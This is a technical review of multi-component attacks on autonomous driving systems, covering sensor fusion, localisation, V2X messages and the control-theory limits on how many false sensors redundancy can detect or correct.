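# Attacks on several components of an autonomous driving system at once, and how to defend against them

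## How an autonomous driving system is built and what it trusts

An autonomous driving system is the hardware and software that senses the road, makes decisions and steers without a human driver. Each of its components, such as a camera, a tracker, a planner or a radio unit, has one function. Developers argue that a vehicle is safe enough for the road in a document called a safety case. The argument often rests on redundancy, which means that several sources supply the same information so that the vehicle can do without any one of them. Redundancy fails if all the sources go wrong together. This rarely happens by chance, since a cracked lens, for example, will not usually disable the radar as well. But an attacker can try to cause it, either by corrupting several components at once or by corrupting one whose errors spread to the others. Whether this works depends a good deal on which components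 rely on which others.

The usual design is a chain of separate modules. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring such systems while they drive, lists five: localisation (where the vehicle is), perception (what surrounds it), prediction (what other road users will do next), planning and control. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, points out that the chain relies on each module assuming the one before it is correct. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, part of the public documentation of an open-source driving system, describes a similar chain in enough detail to trace what happens when a pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing in front of the car. Commercial systems differ in detail, but Waymo describes its robotaxi as following the same outline, with planning based on maps, surrounding objects and their likely movements.

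### From the pedestrian to a detection

The system first senses the pedestrian with cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera records a flat image with detailed colour and texture, but software must infer distance from it. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and uses their reflections to produce a cloud of 3D points, which gives precise distances. Radar measures the range, direction and speed of objects that reflect its radio waves. It keeps working in fog and rain, but its resolution is coarser than that of cameras or LiDAR.

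Waymo (2024) fits its sixth-generation robotaxi with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars whose fields of view overlap, and Waymo (2026) counts on LiDAR and radar to maintain perception where a camera's view is limited. Tesla relies on cameras alone, as Fortune (2025) reported, so whatever redundancy its sensing has comes from several sensors of the same kind. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test these systems. LiDAR and cameras each featured in well over 90% of the systems they worked on, and radar in about half. (Most of the respondents came from research institutes, so the figures describe laboratories better than they describe traffic.)

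Each sensor relies on an assumption about physics. A single camera image can't show whether the light came from a person or from a convincing picture of one. LiDAR and radar send out their own signals and treat a matching return as an echo from a real surface.

In the next stage, detection, a neural network draws a box around the pedestrian in the image and attaches a label and a confidence score, while another network finds boxes in the point cloud. Both networks treat the sensor data, including its time stamps, as correct. They also depend on their training, because they recognise a pedestrian by its similarity to earlier examples. They make mistakes even without an attack. For example, Autoware's perception can mistake trees and poles for pedestrians, according to the notes to its *Crosswalk* module.

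Sensor fusion combines the sensors' data into one estimate, and designs differ in how soon they do it. Early fusion joins raw or nearly raw data, for instance by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image. Intermediate fusion joins features, the numerical patterns that a network extracts on its way to recognising an object. Late fusion lets the software for each sensor finish its own detections and then matches the results. Khan and colleagues write the matching rule for late fusion as

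IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

where b_L is the LiDAR's 3D box around the pedestrian, Proj projects that box onto the image, b_C is the camera's box, and τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Papers use these names differently. Khan and colleagues distinguish only early and late fusion, and their formula for early fusion joins features that each sensor's network has already extracted, which Liao and colleagues would class as intermediate fusion. A single system can also use more than one kind. For example, Autoware's *Perception component design* includes both detectors that take images and point clouds together and a component that merges finished detections.

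Every kind of camera-LiDAR fusion depends on calibration, the record of each sensor's position and direction. If that record is wrong by one degree, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears about half a metre to one side of their true position. Fusion also makes every later component depend on the rule that reconciles the sensors.

### From the detection to the brakes

Each detection describes one instant, so Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* links detections over time. It matches each new detection to the objects it already follows, gives every object an identity number and estimates its velocity. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be next and corrects the prediction with each measurement. For the pedestrian, it runs a walking model and a bicycle model side by side in case the label changes.

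Autoware's tracker accepts up to 12 streams of detections. For each stream, engineers specify whether the tracker "can trust" the reported size, class, orientation and probability that the object exists. All of these settings are on by default. Information also flows backwards, because another Autoware module uses existing tracks to keep an object in view when a detector briefly misses it. This smooths over ordinary dropouts, but it also means that a detection can exist only because of an earlier one.

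The prediction component estimates where a tracked pedestrian will go next. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024), which compared methods on recordings from an autonomous vehicle in Tartu, Estonia, reports that the pedestrian's previous positions are the most common basis for prediction. An older version of Autoware's *map based prediction* also uses the map. If someone is walking on a crossing, it predicts a path to the exit ahead of them. If they are standing still, it predicts two paths, one to each side, because it can't tell which way they will go. The component therefore assumes that the tracker's velocity is correct and that the crossing on the map exists.

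The planner then decides whether to stop. Autoware's crosswalk module compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. It plans a stop if the times are close, but not if one will pass well before the other. Suppose the car is 40 metres from that point, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian is 6 metres from it, walking at 1.5 metres per second. Both would arrive after 4 seconds, so the car stops. If the tracker had wrongly estimated the walking speed at 0.5 metres per second, the module would have calculated 12 seconds for the pedestrian and planned no stop until a later estimate corrected the speed. The module also depends on the map for the crossing's position and on perception for the pedestrian signal's state.

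Two other features make the planner less dependent on this one calculation. Autoware's *Planning component design* gives it the bare positions of obstacles as well as the labelled objects, so that it can make an emergency stop for a pedestrian whom no detector recognises. Those positions come from the LiDAR point cloud, so they still depend on the sensor but not on the detector. A validator, separate from the planning modules, also checks the finished trajectory for collisions and other faults. It can reject a bad plan, but it cannot check for a collision with a pedestrian who is missing from its inputs.

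The planner outputs a trajectory that usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. In Autoware's *Control component design*, the controller converts this trajectory into a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration, on the assumption that the trajectory is safe to follow. A gate then selects one source of commands (the trajectory, a human operator or the emergency system) and limits abnormal values such as a sudden change of steering. Separate checkers, including automatic emergency braking, monitor the result. The gate's limits catch only abnormal commands, so they would not stop the car from holding a steady speed towards an undetected pedestrian.

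Commands reach the steering and brakes over the in-vehicle network, typically in a protocol specific to the vehicle. Autoware's *Vehicle Interface* page gives CAN (Controller Area Network) as an example. The vehicle also sends data back. In Autoware's *Vehicle interface design*, its measured speed goes to localisation and its measured steering angle to control. The software depends on commands arriving unaltered and on these reports being true. It also depends on timing, since a car can travel a metre in a tenth of a second. Autoware's *Architecture design* treats low delay as desirable and predictable delay as essential.

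### Position, maps and radio messages

Every step so far depends on a correct estimate of the car's own position. The Autoware tracker places objects in map coordinates, so an error in the car's position shifts the pedestrian's tracked position relative to the crossing. By default, the tracker does not account for uncertainty in the car's own motion. Autoware's *Localization component design* describes what position and motion data the common sources can provide, and under which conditions.

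| Source | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR matched to a point-cloud map | Position to about 10 cm | Surroundings with plenty of structure, little changed since mapping |
| GNSS | Position to about 10 m, or about 10 cm with real-time corrections | Open sky |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation, which add up to a change of position | Flat, smooth road; its bias varies with temperature |
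| Wheel speed sensor | Speed and distance travelled | Tyres that do not slip |

In the default setup of Autoware's *Localization*, a Kalman filter combines position from LiDAR matching with motion from the inertial sensor and the wheels. GNSS mainly provides the starting point. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give GNSS a larger role in *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. They write that self-driving cars typically locate themselves by GNSS or by vision against a high-definition map, and rely heavily on fusion because they need to know which lane they are in. Waymo's robotaxi matches custom maps to live sensor data, according to Automotive Dive.

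The Autoware design also lists its prerequisites. The input data must not be defective, the time stamps must be exact, the sensors must be positioned as calibrated, and the map must not differ greatly from the real surroundings. Engineers write such lists with faults in mind, but an attacker could also make any of these conditions fail. The design uses the same LiDAR point cloud to locate the car and to detect pedestrians, so although localisation and detection are separate components, neither is an independent check on the other.

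A vehicle receives outside information through V2X, which is radio communication with other vehicles, roadside units or networks. Autoware makes modest use of V2X. It describes an arbiter that merges traffic-signal states received by radio with those the cameras recognise. In collaborative perception, which uses V2X more extensively, vehicles share raw sensor data (early fusion), features (intermediate fusion) or finished detections (late fusion). Raw data need the most bandwidth and finished detections the least. Even so, among the V2X users on modular systems whom Liao and colleagues surveyed, 72% transmitted raw data, 59% transmitted features (some did both) and none transmitted finished detections.

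With collaborative perception, a car on the far side of a parked van could report the pedestrian before any of the vehicle's own sensors had a line of sight. Such early reports are the main benefit of sharing, but the receiving vehicle has no data of its own to check them against, so it must rely on the other car's sensors, software, clock and position.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with a single learned model that maps sensor data directly to driving actions or a trajectory, so no separate tracker passes a pedestrian's velocity to a planner. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 80% of participants worked on modular systems and 20% on end-to-end ones. Researchers tended to see the end-to-end design as simpler because it has fewer interfaces, while people concerned with deployment found it harder to validate and debug.

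An end-to-end model involves a similar trade-off for security. It removes the hand-offs where one module accepts another's errors, but it also removes the places where checks could be added. *EvoEye*, for example, draws its warning signals from perception outputs, predicted trajectories, plans and control commands, but a single network exposes few of these. Both designs still rely on sensors and training data.

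Some systems mix these designs. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* lets rule-based planners, learned modules and single networks all propose trajectories, and a selector checks them and picks one. In version 2.0.0, the selector does not run yet and only one planner works at a time. The rule-based planner is the default, and the learned alternative passes through the same validator. Research on attacks also focuses more on the older design. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their study, so their findings on how errors spread between modules may not apply to it.

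### Three layers and a few security terms

Attacks and defences act at three layers. The physical layer consists of the sensors and their surroundings, the communication layer consists of the networks and messages, and the model layer consists of the learned software, such as the detectors. A single piece of information can pass through all three. For example, when another car reports the pedestrian behind the van, its sensors record the scene, its detector finds the pedestrian in the sensor data, and its radio sends the report.

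Spoofing makes a receiver or sensor accept a false signal as real. Jamming drowns out the true signal, so the receiver gets nothing usable. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in a way a person would overlook, to make a learned model give the wrong output. Data have integrity if nobody has falsified them at the source, in transit or in storage.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker has no knowledge of the system's internals and relies on observed inputs and outputs, or on an attack that succeeded on a different model. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. In the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar mostly assumed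 white-box knowledge. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but is poor evidence of how many people could exploit it.

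## What counts as an attack on several components at once

An attack can make several components produce wrong results in one of three ways. In a common-cause attack, a single manipulation corrupts several components, as when one object in the road misleads both the camera and the LiDAR. In a coordinated attack, the attacker manipulates different components separately so that their false results agree. In a propagating attack, the attacker manipulates one component, and its error spreads to others that are working as designed.

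Two of these ideas have counterparts in the study of accidents. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 also recognises cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. Both are dependent failures. According to *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, a guide by the safety consultancy exida, failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together does not equal the product of their separate probabilities.

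Suppose, for illustration, that a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If a condition that blinds both sensors also arises once in 10,000 encounters, each sensor's miss rate rises only to about 1.1 per 1,000, but both miss the same pedestrian about a hundred times as often as before. Even this corrected rate is of little use for an attack, because the attacker chooses when the condition arises.

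Coordinated attacks have no obvious counterpart in the standard, since separate accidental faults have no reason to agree. An engineer could object that the attacker is the single cause behind all the manipulations, which would make every coordinated attack a common-cause one. That is a fair point, and the three kinds are only working distinctions. They are still useful because they call for different defences. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, recommend a diversity of sensors and algorithms against failures with a common cause, but warn that combining LiDAR and camera data still struggles against coordinated attacks on several sensors. (Their own tests, on a small research car, covered a blinded camera and tampered software, not a coordinated attack.)

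*SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bulusu's review of machines that combine computing with physical processes, defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, such as a sensor reading. An error is the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its own state. A failure occurs when errors grow until the system breaks a condition that its safety or mission depends on. The three kinds of attack differ in how many faults the attacker causes directly.

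| Kind of attack | Manipulations | Components with a direct fault | Why several components go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | One | Several | The same manipulation reaches all of them |
| Coordinated | Several | Several | The attacker matches the manipulations to one another |
| Propagating | One | One | Other components use the false output |

Any of the three may also cross layers. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer attacks as ones that use partial weaknesses in several layers and exploit the interactions between them. It illustrates them with three scenarios, which it does not test experimentally. In the first, an attacker alters the vehicle's surroundings and also attacks the learned model that interprets them. In the second, the attacker fakes a satellite position and alters messages from other vehicles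 to support it. In the third, the attacker learns about the vehicle's software from information that its hardware leaks, and then inserts malicious code. The paper's layers differ slightly from the physical, communication and model layers, because it groups learned models with ordinary software in a "cyber" layer.

An attack can affect several layers without being coordinated. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026) made real onboard and roadside radio units accept a false satellite position, which then entered the messages that vehicles use to announce where they are. The false position degraded the service, and nothing detected it. This was one manipulation at the physical layer with consequences at the communication layer. The journeys were synthetic, so the test provides little evidence of how a moving car would have responded.

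### Where the boundaries lie

An attack on a single sensor may affect only that sensor. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that removing an object from the LiDAR data achieves nothing if the camera still detects the object. But if the false LiDAR data outweigh the camera data in the fused result, the same manipulation becomes a propagating attack. Whether an attack counts as propagating therefore depends on the vehicle as well as on the attack.

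For most published attacks, nobody has checked which of these happens. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of them under sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would handle the weakness those studies had just demonstrated.

One professional told Liao and colleagues that heavy rain or fog often degrades both LiDAR and cameras. The effect can resemble an attack, but nobody chooses where fog forms, and engineers can use weather records to estimate how often it will occur. Fog also usually affects the whole scene, which gives the vehicle a reasonable chance of noticing and slowing down, whereas an attacker can make one object disappear at one moment and leave everything else looking normal.

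A network intrusion also spreads, as the intruder gains control of one computer and uses it to reach another. Bulusu notes that CAN, the in-vehicle network, does not authenticate its messages, so an intruder with access to it can send commands that override the legitimate ones. In a propagating attack, by contrast, false data spread between components without the attacker gaining further access. Every computer may be running the right software and processing its inputs correctly, so the planner can produce a dangerous plan without containing any malicious code.

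The two can overlap. An intruder who takes over one computer and makes it report a false position has started a propagating attack, even if the intrusion spreads no further.

### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a single object that defeats two sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenges the assumption that an attacker cannot corrupt every source at the same time. It presents an object that both camera-based and LiDAR-based detection missed. The object's shape affected the image and the point cloud together, so one manipulation caused two neural networks to make different mistakes, and their false results matched without any further effort. This is a common-cause attack, even though it exploits more than one weakness, because a defender needs to know whether one action can defeat both sensors.

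Cao and colleagues have less evidence for their attack under conditions closer to real driving. They evaluated it mainly on recorded road scenes. They also tested a physical object with a LiDAR mounted on a real vehicle, but tested the camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature setting. The collisions took place in a simulator. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used a real autonomous-vehicle testbed and hid a vehicle from a perception system that combined LiDAR, camera and radar. Adding a third kind of sensor therefore did not restore the independence that the safety argument depends on.

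An attack that falsifies only the vehicle's position is a propagating attack, even if it distorts every later calculation. Detection, prediction and planning go wrong because they use the false position. This case is harder to classify because it looks like a common-cause attack, with many components wrong for one reason.

Whether an attack is common-cause or propagating can depend on how the components are connected. Suppose the localisation component and the radio unit each have their own satellite receiver. A false signal that reaches both receivers is a common-cause attack. If the radio unit instead takes its position from localisation, the same signal produces a propagating attack. A passenger would notice no difference, but the difference affects which defences work. A check on the localisation output could also protect the radio unit in the second design, but not in the first, where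 the radio unit does not use that output.

Zhang and colleagues, who map attacks as graphs of errors passing between components, tested this case on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre before detection and tracking. In one example, the prediction component then wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The shift affected every tracked object alike, so comparing the tracks with one another would not have exposed it. The experiment does not show how easily an attacker could cause such a position error. According to the same review, fusing satellite positioning with inertial sensors, LiDAR and cameras reduces the effect of a false satellite signal.

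The last case is a false message that agrees with a false sensor reading. Normally, a mismatch between messages and sensor readings helps to expose false data in either. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a defence that compares the position in a V2X message with LiDAR, radar and the vehicle's own estimate of its motion. If a message places a car where the sensors detect nothing, the system escalates the message for closer examination. Authentication cannot replace this comparison, because it does not check the position against physical reality. But the comparison works only if the sensor data are reliable. Even without an attack, bad weather can make the sensor data unusable for the comparison. The system then escalates every message that contains a position, which causes more false alarms.

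Whether the agreement is a coordinated attack depends on how it arose. If someone falsified the message and the sensor reading separately and made them match, as in the scenario that Higgins and colleagues describe, the attack is coordinated. If one false satellite signal misled both the vehicle and an honest neighbour, the neighbour's message is not forged and the attack is common-cause. If the neighbour merely repeated data it had received from the vehicle, the error has propagated and returned as apparently independent confirmation. The vehicle might hold identical data in all three cases, so agreement between two sources is weak evidence until the system has established where each got its information.

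### How far researchers have tested each kind

Most of the perception attacks that Khan and colleagues reviewed were tested only on recorded data or in simulation, and a smaller number were tested physically. The evidence for attacks on several components is just as uneven, with the strongest for common-cause attacks and the weakest for coordinated ones.

| Kind of attack | Real hardware | Recorded data | Simulation | Conjecture |
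|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | Three kinds of sensor on a vehicle testbed (Zhu and colleagues); LiDAR on a vehicle and both sensors in miniature (Cao and colleagues) | Road scenes (Cao and colleagues) | Collisions (Cao and colleagues) | |
| Coordinated | None in these driving studies | Matching false camera and LiDAR data (Khan and Hasan) | | Sensors with messages (Higgins and colleagues); several sensors (Zhang and colleagues) |
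| Propagating | False position entering radio messages (Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego) | Position error reaching prediction (Zhang and colleagues) | False positions in shared messages (*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*) | |

In the main experiment on coordinated attacks, Khan and Hasan (2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom*) inserted matching false objects into the camera and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted 85.5% of them. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker could mislead physical sensors, keep the two manipulations aligned while a car moved, or sustain the illusion long enough to affect a tracker. Khan and Hasan leave the physical test to future work. They also report no comparison with false data in only one sensor, so the result doesn't show how much the agreement between sensors contributed. The review by Khan and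 colleagues includes a simulation of the same idea, but it isn't independent confirmation because Khan and Hasan co-wrote the review.

Zhang and colleagues list joint attacks on several sensors among 12 underexplored threats. They ran small experiments on three of these threats, but not on joint attacks.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran, was a coordinated attack. Bulusu describes how it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators to hide the damage while it ran the centrifuges at destructive speeds. This shows that attackers have coordinated false readings with false commands, but Stuxnet worked inside an industrial control system, so it is poor evidence that someone at the roadside could do the same to a passing car's sensors.

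Physical evidence for propagating attacks is more mixed than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues credit Lou and colleagues with the first physical demonstration of an attack on trajectory prediction. Objects placed around a parked car caused detection errors, so the system predicted that the car would move and braked hard. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, does not predict the movement of such a static object. The error would not have spread further in that system. An attack demonstrated on one driving system may therefore not work on another, even if both contain the same vulnerable model.

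Simulations can also skip an important step. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers altered V2X messages and GPS spoofing, and it represents the spoofing by changing the position that one vehicle communicates to another. This is a reasonable way to study the effect on the receiving vehicle, but it assumes that the spoofing has already succeeded.

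### What people who test these systems say

The survey by Liao and colleagues, published in December 2025, gives some idea of how much attention the problem gets. After six hours of discussions with four professionals, they wrote a questionnaire of 107 questions. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses and kept 90, then added 10 from a pilot. Of the 100 respondents, 59 worked in research institutes.

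Liao and colleagues conclude that attacks can affect several components at once. They say that a major challenge is building defences that work across the physical, communication and model layers without seriously slowing or degrading the system. This is their own synthesis of the literature and the survey responses. They do not report asking respondents about common-cause, coordinated or propagating attacks, so we can't tell from the survey how many testers would describe the problem this way.

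In a follow-up with open-ended questions, 26% of the answers raised attacks, and 84% of those came from academics. The exact percentages are consistent with 19 of 73 answers, 16 from academics and 3 from industry. By the same arithmetic, 23 industry answers asked for a wider range of corner cases (rare and extreme driving situations), compared with 20 from academics. Industry respondents therefore raised corner cases nearly eight times as often as attacks, while academics raised the two almost equally often.

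These numbers are small and come from an unrepresentative sample. Liao and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and email addresses published on the code-sharing site GitHub. They acknowledge that this may favour academics and open-source developers and under-represent people working on confidential commercial systems. About half of the respondents came from China, the United States and Japan. For the follow-up, the researchers report sending several questions to each of 27 people, all of whom had given particularly low or high ratings and were willing to continue. The 19 answers about attacks may therefore come from fewer than 19 people.

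The gap may mean that industry neglects the risk. One respondent complained that vehicle security gets too little attention, "maybe only until the accident happens". Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that companies react to incidents instead of designing for security from the start.

The other reading is that people who build these vehicles are realistic about how hard the attacks are. The review by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for this. An attacker rarely knows exactly which sensors and software the target uses, and weather, lighting and noise make the effect less precise. Many attacks have to succeed over several consecutive frames, and one team found it substantially harder to sustain a prediction error for six frames than to cause it in one. To force an emergency response, a false object must also appear close to the car's path, where LiDAR and cameras capture the most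 detail and are hardest to mislead.

The survey does not show which of these readings is right. A short answer about testing needs shows what a respondent thought of first, and 54% of all participants had carried out adversarial testing, so respondents who did not mention attacks may still have known about them. The experiments are better evidence, and they support different readings for different attacks. It is reasonable to be sceptical of coordinated attacks on moving vehicles, because nobody in these studies has demonstrated one physically. Scepticism about common-cause attacks is much harder to justify, because Zhu and colleagues hid a vehicle from three kinds of sensor on real hardware.

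## How many false sensors redundancy can tolerate

The usual remedy for a false reading is another sensor. If a vehicle measures its position in three ways and one measurement is false, the other two can outvote it, and five measurements ought to do better than three. The argument has four premises:

- The sensors that nobody has attacked can determine what the vehicle needs to know.
- Only a few sensors are false.
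- Sensors go wrong independently, so one false reading doesn't make another more likely.
- The vehicle's model of its own motion is right, so it can compare readings from different moments.

Control theorists have worked out exactly how many false sensors a system can tolerate, given what its other sensors measure. For a car, the hardest assumption to justify is that the sensors are independent.

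### A model of a car and its sensors

The theory describes a vehicle by a short list of numbers called its state, written x. For a car on a straight road, the state could be its position and speed. Two equations describe how the state changes and what the sensors report:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The matrix A turns the present state into the next one. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and constant speed, the new position is the old position plus 0.1 times the speed. The vector y(t) holds the readings of all p sensors, and each row of C describes what one of them measures. A position sensor has the row (1, 0) because it measures only the first number in the state, and a speed sensor has the row (0, 1). The vector e(t) is the attack, and its entry for a sensor is zero unless that sensor has been attacked.

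Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, use this model with an extra term for known inputs such as braking, which the vehicle can subtract. They assume that the attacker can reach at most s sensors and that the set of attacked sensors stays the same, but they set no limit on the size of the false readings or on how they change over time. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, consider a fixed set realistic if reaching a new sensor takes much longer than the system takes to change. That seems fair for an attacker who has tampered with a sensor's wiring, but less obviously so for interference from outside the car, which may reach different sensors as the car moves.

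A system is observable if its sensor readings over several time steps are enough to work out its state. Two readings from a position sensor, a tenth of a second apart, give both position and speed, so one position sensor makes the car observable. A speed sensor alone does not, because cars at 20 metres and 26 metres produce identical readings if they travel at the same speed.

A system is s-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any s sensors. This must hold for every choice of s sensors, so a system with even one irreplaceable sensor does not have the property. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) uses the name "redundant observability" for the same idea.

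### Why correction needs twice as much redundancy as detection

Without noise, s-sparse observability is enough to detect any attack on up to s sensors. To escape detection, the false and true readings together would have to match some state x′ other than the true state x. The unattacked sensors would then give the same readings for x′ as for x. But at least p − s sensors are unattacked, and s-sparse observability means that any p − s sensors determine the state, so no such x′ exists.

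Lee and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary. If it fails, there are two states that at most s sensors can tell apart, and false readings from those sensors can make one state look exactly like the other. Recent work still depends on this result. For example, *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) assumes the condition to rule out undetectable attacks.

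Detecting that something is wrong does not identify which sensors to ignore. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the vehicle can recover its true state from any attack on s sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that it remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

To see why this is sufficient, suppose that two explanations fit the same readings. In one, the state is x and the attack is E. In the other, the state is x′ and the attack is E′. Each attack involves at most s sensors. Let O be the matrix that turns a starting state into all the readings over the period. Then

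Ox + E = Ox′ + E′, so O(x − x′) = E′ − E

The right-hand side is zero except at the sensors involved in either attack, of which there are at most 2s. The remaining sensors, at least p − 2s of them, therefore give the same readings for x and x′. Since the system is 2s-sparse observable, these sensors determine the state, so x = x′.

To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the system unobservable. Then two different states, x and x′, produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. If half of the 2s sensors give the readings for x and the other half give the readings for x′, either half could be false. Both explanations involve s false sensors and fit the data, so no algorithm could reliably choose between them.

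At least one sensor must be left after 2s sensors are removed, so 2s must be less than p, which means that fewer than half the sensors can be false. Correcting one false sensor takes at least three sensors, correcting two takes at least five, and each further one takes two more. *Towards Resilient Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that the cost of redundant sensors can be prohibitive for mass-produced cars.

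The same arithmetic appears in error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) drew on work on these codes in their early paper on false sensors, *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, treat each sensor's readings over time as one symbol in a codeword. If a system is θ-sparse observable, any two different states produce codewords that differ in at least θ + 1 symbols. Changing θ symbols can't turn one valid codeword into another, so the vehicle can detect up to θ false sensors. To correct the errors, the vehicle needs the altered codeword to be closer to the true one than to any other, so fewer than (θ + 1)/2 symbols can be false.

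Their example shows that half the sensors is only an upper limit, and that fewer false sensors can still hide the vehicle's true state. It has five sensors, two of them false, and θ equal to 3. Two of the possible states have codewords that differ in only four symbols. If the sensors report two of those symbols from one state and two from the other, the vehicle cannot tell which state is real.

### Three position sensors, and then two

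Suppose three position sensors read 20.1, 19.9 and 26.0 metres at the same moment, and a working sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. The average is 22.0 metres, which matches none of the readings, so a vote gives a better estimate. Any one of these sensors can determine the position alone, so the car is 2-sparse observable and can correct one false sensor. If the car is at about 20 metres, only the third sensor is false, but if it is at about 26 metres, the first two are. If at most one sensor is false, the car must therefore be at about 20 metres.

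Now suppose that two sensors are false and agree, so the readings are 20.1, 26.0 and 26.0 metres. The car can still detect the attack, because working sensors could not differ by 5.9 metres. But the vote chooses the position that requires the fewest false sensors, which is now 26 metres, so it rejects the only true reading. If all three sensors were false and agreed, the car would not detect the attack.

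Next, replace one of the position sensors with a speed sensor. The car still has three sensors, and each works as well as before. Ignoring noise, suppose they give these readings:

| Time (seconds) | Position sensor A (metres) | Position sensor B (metres) | Speed sensor (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 28 | 10 |

The position sensors disagree, so at least one is false. But both show the car moving at 10 metres per second, which matches the speed sensor. Either A is right and B reads 6 metres too high, or B is right and A reads 6 metres too low. Each explanation involves one false sensor, and the speed reading fits both. The car is 1-sparse observable, because it can lose any one sensor and still work out its state. It isn't 2-sparse observable, because losing both position sensors leaves only the speed. So the car can always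 detect one false sensor but cannot always correct it.

The car can still correct some attacks. If the speed sensor read 15 metres per second while both position sensors showed the car moving at 10, the false sensor would be obvious. If position sensor B jumped from 20 to 26 metres within a tenth of a second, that would imply a speed of 60 metres per second, and the car could reject the reading. The theorem concerns what the car can guarantee against the worst attack.

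The same check works for other combinations of sensors:

| Sensors | False sensors the vehicle can always detect | False sensors the vehicle can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 position | 4 | 2 |
| 3 position | 2 | 1 |
| 2 position, 1 speed | 1 | 0 |
| 2 position, 10 speed | 1 | 0 |
| 1 position, 2 speed | 0 | 0 |

The row with ten speed sensors shows most clearly why counting sensors is misleading. The car has twelve sensors in total, but the extra speed sensors do not help it correct a false position.

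Autoware's default localisation resembles the last row, because LiDAR matching is its only regular measurement of position. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the car will detect even one attack. In practice, the car can partly check the LiDAR position by adding up its movements from a roughly known starting point, but the errors in that sum grow with distance.

### Shared causes and deliberate ones

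A shared cause makes simultaneous failures far more common than the separate failure rates suggest, even if it accounts for only a few failures. Suppose that two sensors each fail once in 1,000 trips, and that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail on the same trip is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 1 in 20,000, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent. Each sensor still fails exactly once in 1,000 trips, so tests of each sensor on its own would show no difference.

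A third sensor adds almost no protection against simultaneous failure if the shared cause disables all three. Three sensors that failed independently would all fail together once in a billion trips. With the shared cause, they fail together about once in 20,000 trips, which is nearly as often as two sensors do.

This calculation still assumes that sensors fail by chance, in which case two faulty sensors will usually disagree. Suppose a faulty position sensor is equally likely to give any reading along a 100-metre stretch of road. The chance that a second faulty sensor's reading falls within 0.4 metres of the first is less than 1%, so the two will rarely form a false majority. An attacker who controls both can make them agree every time, so the probability of a double fault is a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

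This problem doesn't affect the theorems, because they contain no probabilities. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the vehicle's state, its model and every measurement, and who coordinates all the false sensors. The guarantee still holds against this attacker if at most s sensors are false.

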